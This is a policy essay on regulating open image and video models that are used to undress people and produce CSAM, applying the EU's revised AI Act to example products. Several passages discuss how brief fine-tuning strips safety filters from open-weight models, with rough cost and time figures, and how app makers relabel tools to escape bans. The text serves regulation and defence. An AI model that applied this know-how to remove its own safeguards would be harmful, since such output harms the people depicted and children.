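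Among open-model developers, Black Forest Labs already combines several safeguards, while most developers of popular open video models report doing very little. A rule requiring safeguards would make those developers do roughly what Black Forest Labs already does. This is much easier to defend than requiring that models be unable to produce prohibited content, though it wouldn't ensure that the safeguards survive fine-tuning.

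### Banning tools made for abuse

A ban limited to tools built for abuse affects far fewer lawful users than a broader ban. Köver describes a typical undressing service that needs only an ordinary portrait and gives new users a few free pictures in exchange for an email address. Even children can use such services. Shultz and colleagues say these apps make millions of euros a year, so a ban can threaten their operators' income. The same reasoning applies to the specialised CSAM models that IWF analysts found on an offenders' forum, which have no innocent purpose that a court would need to protect.

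People don't need a purpose-built tool to undress someone in an image. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes a European watchdog's finding that seven of nine leading image tools on Hugging Face would undress a woman when asked plainly. Only 3 percent had any moderation, presumably out of a larger group, since 3 percent of nine is less than one tool. If these tools are general image editors, a ban based on purpose wouldn't cover them. It would also encourage the maker of an undressing app to relabel it as an editor.

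Courts can detect some relabelling if they look beyond the advertising. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann want authorities to consider what a system does, how people could use it, what it is for and what data trained it. If an app was trained on pairs of dressed and undressed bodies, its developer would struggle to claim that it was made for editing holiday photos. A ban based on purpose would still not cover a truly general model, so it needs another rule as well.

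### Punishing use

A rule against making or sharing prohibited images holds the person who does so responsible, without restricting artists who use the same model lawfully. It also covers more tools than a capability rule can, because it applies to the models people downloaded in 2022, next year's models and ordinary editing software. A court applying it never has to decide what a model was capable of.

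Rules that target use are hard to enforce because violations are hard to detect. Shultz and colleagues point out that countries with such laws still struggle to deter people, because perpetrators are often hard to identify and much of the reporting falls to victims. A victim may never learn of an image that someone generates at home and keeps. The risk of being caught seems to matter to offenders, but those who use open-weight models can largely avoid it.

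Defenders of use rules can point out that much of the harm involves sharing, which leaves evidence, and that many offenders are unsophisticated, like the teenagers police arrested over South Korea's wave of sexual deepfakes. Criminal law can therefore work against images that people pass around a school, though usually after the victim has suffered.

This doesn't help with images that nobody shares. To detect those, the state would have to inspect what people generate on their own computers, including the computers of millions who have done nothing wrong. A government could instead make private generation a crime and accept that it will mostly discover violations while investigating something else. Such a law would allow prosecutions when police seize a device, but it is unlikely to deter many people. When the image shows an invented child, the American ruling on private possession limits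 even those prosecutions.

### Duties on hosts, app stores and payment firms

Shultz and colleagues want the law to cover the companies that abusive services depend on. App stores, payment providers, web hosts and domain registrars would have to check whom they serve, and could be liable for failing to prevent abuse, an idea borrowed from British law. Regulators would act without waiting for a victim's complaint and judge their success by how much abuse they prevented, instead of how many pages they took down.

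App stores, search engines and payment firms are easier to find than users. The European Commission says app stores are often the main way people reach undressing apps, with search engines as another route. These companies can also act without knowing what a model can do. A payment firm, for example, can refuse to serve an undressing service whether or not its model is hardened.

Search engines could do more. Authorities seized the deepfake site CFAKE in June 2026, but when Shultz and colleagues searched at the end of September, Google still returned results from it for ten members of the European Parliament. They want search engines to remove every result for a seized domain automatically. This wouldn't recover the pictures, but people who search for a politician's name would no longer see results advertising them.

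Pressure of this kind from payment processors has already helped push Civitai, a major host, to ban models of real people. Users then moved many of the models elsewhere, so critics can fairly say that such pressure relocates the material. Supporters can reply that each move loses some of the audience, most of whom download adapters but never train one.

Payment firms have little power over people who give models away for free. They may also cut off lawful sexual material to avoid risk, and the artists who lose income have no say in the decision. Duties on hosts carry a similar danger, because automatic scanners flag innocent adapters too. A rule could require hosts to explain removals and hear appeals, and could penalise them for ignoring specific warnings rather than for every abusive file they miss. More abusive files would stay up for longer, but hosts would have less reason to delete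 everything doubtful.

### Three products under the EU's wording

The EU's new rules combine several of these targets, and how they apply depends heavily on the details. Suppose three businesses each release a product in the EU after 2 December 2026. One is an app built to undress people in photographs, another is a general open-weight photo-editing model with no safeguards, and the third is a similar model whose developer filtered out sexual imagery and erased what remained. Assume that both models come with the code needed to run them, so that authorities treat them as AI systems and not just files of weights.

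The app is the simplest case because its purpose is to make the prohibited images, so it doesn't matter how easily anyone could modify it. Its maker could avoid the ban only by reliably obtaining and proving the consent of the people shown, and an email address isn't enough to do that. The maker is responsible for the app even if it was built on someone else's open model.

The unfiltered model has no prohibited purpose, so authorities would assess what it foreseeably does. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*, they must consider the functions it offers users as well as its design, training and capabilities. This model accepts photographs of real people and can draw naked bodies, so users could foreseeably make nude images of real people without modifying it. With no safeguards, it would very probably fall under the ban. A filter that users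 can leave out probably wouldn't change that, because the regulation calls for safeguards that withstand foreseeable circumvention that doesn't take significant technical modification.

For the filtered model, the outcome depends on what counts as a "significant technical modification." Suppose the model produces a prohibited picture once in 100,000 attempts as released, and once in four after 16 minutes of fine-tuning. At two seconds a picture, someone using the released model would need about a week of continuous generation for a 95 percent chance of getting one. With fine-tuning, they would need less than 17 minutes in total.

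| Product | If brief fine-tuning is a significant modification | If it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Undressing app | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Unfiltered open model | Very probably prohibited | Very probably prohibited |
| Filtered open model | Probably allowed | Probably prohibited |

If fine-tuning is significant, authorities will judge the filtered model by the one-week figure. The developer then has a decent argument that its safeguards "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of abuse, and other developers have a reason to copy them. If fine-tuning isn't significant, authorities will judge the model by the 17-minute figure, and the developer's filtering and erasure will count for almost nothing. The safeguards rule would then become an inability rule for open-weight models, since nobody knows how to make them reliably resist retraining.

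*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains when, under an earlier set of EU guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on obligations as the provider of a new one. The Commission generally presumes a "significant change" if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that trained the original. For a model that took 150,000 processor-hours to train, roughly the figure for the first Stable Diffusion models, the threshold is 50,000 hours. By analogy, sixteen minutes of fine-tuning would fall far short of a significant change, since it takes nearly 190,000 times less computation than the threshold.

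But the threshold in those guidelines determines who has to document a new model, and setting it high spares small companies from paperwork. In the new bans, the same threshold would make the original developer responsible for nearly everything that other people do to its model. That difference is a reason not to carry the number over automatically.

The other side can appeal to the apparent purpose of the wording. Köver reads the new rules as treating a deliberately altered open model as a separate system, for which the person who altered it is liable. Alexandersson takes a similar view of someone who fine-tunes a model or makes an adapter to undress people. This doesn't quite settle the matter, because two people can be liable at once. Someone who needed only sixteen minutes of training to make an abusive new system could be responsible for it, but the developer who made this so easy could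 still be liable too.

A compromise would treat training as significant but downloading a finished adapter as insignificant. This matches what most users do, but a model that complied at release could stop complying a month later because a stranger published an adapter that makes abuse easy. Authorities could deal with this through the developer's duty to correct misuse. They might expect the developer to report the adapter to hosting sites and strengthen its next model, without treating the original release as unlawful.

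Counting fine-tuning as significant is easier to defend as policy, provided that the developer had to test for it and publish the results, because it gives developers a duty they can carry out. But lawmakers who choose this option should say that they accept that a determined person will be able to restore the ability in an afternoon.

### Standards short of inability

Lawmakers could also set a minimum level of effort for restoring an ability, measured by the computing hours, pictures and skill an attacker needs. This would replace arguments about the word "significant" with a measurable threshold, and it is the most direct use of Creţu and colleagues' security condition. Authorised testers would fine-tune the model in several ways, record the successful attack that took the least effort, and check that the model was still useful for lawful purposes.

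It is hard to set a minimum attack cost that developers can meet and that would also deter someone. Maiwald and colleagues' estimate of $50 for ten hours on one processor implies about $5 an hour. At that price, the 16-minute attack costs just over a dollar, and a defence that made it take 25 times as long, like the best result reported for Patronus, would raise the cost to about $33. A minimum of $10,000 would require a 7,500-fold increase. These sums leave out the attacker's time and the cost of finding pictures, but published defences are clearly much closer to $33 than to $10,000.

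A cost standard would also need regular retesting, because attacks improve and computing gets cheaper. It measures only what the first attacker spends, so a regulator would also have to track how easily people can find altered copies of the model. Developers might object that they can't control how copies spread, so the best approach is to hold them responsible for the cost of the first attack and hosts responsible for the spread of altered copies.

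Documented filtering is easier to check. Suppose a developer says that fewer than one in 1,000 pictures left in its training set show a child. An auditor can draw 2,995 pictures at random and, if none shows a child, accept the claim with 95 percent confidence. A sample that size would be expected to include about 18 pictures of children from Creţu and colleagues' smaller filtered collection and about 60 from the larger one, so the check would have revealed that both exceeded the limit. A few people could do it in a day or two.

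The auditor would need to know that the sample came from the data used in training, and would need legal protection in case it contained CSAM. Even then, the check would show only that the developer removed the pictures, not that the model is unable to produce prohibited content. It is therefore reasonable to require developers, as a minimum, to filter their training data and document how they did it, but meeting that requirement is a poor reason to declare a model safe.

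Creţu prefers to regulate, or at least change, the process developers follow. In an interview with Koltermann, she said that companies should evaluate their safeguards openly, test them against realistic adversaries, share the results and look for side effects. A developer can comply with this whatever the results are, but it could also comply by running a weak test, publishing a flattering figure and carrying on as before. Lawmakers could prevent some of this by specifying the tests. For an open-weight model, a realistic test has to include an adversary who fine-tunes the model. None of the ten video developers that Kamachee and colleagues examined reported testing after fine-tuning, so even this requirement would change what developers do.

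Process rules also need public information and staff to read it. Köver notes that Germany's Federal Network Agency, which enforces the AI Act there, has received more than 40 new posts. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*, a joint analysis with groups including European Digital Rights, Access Now and Amnesty International, calls the harms behind the new bans "real and severe" but criticizes legislators for adding the bans to a package that was presented as technical simplification, delayed other safeguards and weakened transparency. If regulators and outsiders can't see what developers tested, a process standard will be hard to enforce.

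A staged-release rule would require developers to offer a model as a hosted service before publishing its weights. The regulator would need to know how many people tried to make prohibited content, how often they succeeded, and whether the success rate fell as the developer made repairs. It would also have to set in advance the highest success rate at which the developer may publish the weights, since a company that has already promised a release date has an incentive to call any rate acceptable. Small developers that can't afford their own hosting could use a shared service.

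These figures would leave out offenders who avoid hosted models. To learn what those offenders could do with the weights, the developer would have to let authorised testers fine-tune the model during the same period, while it could still decide not to publish them.
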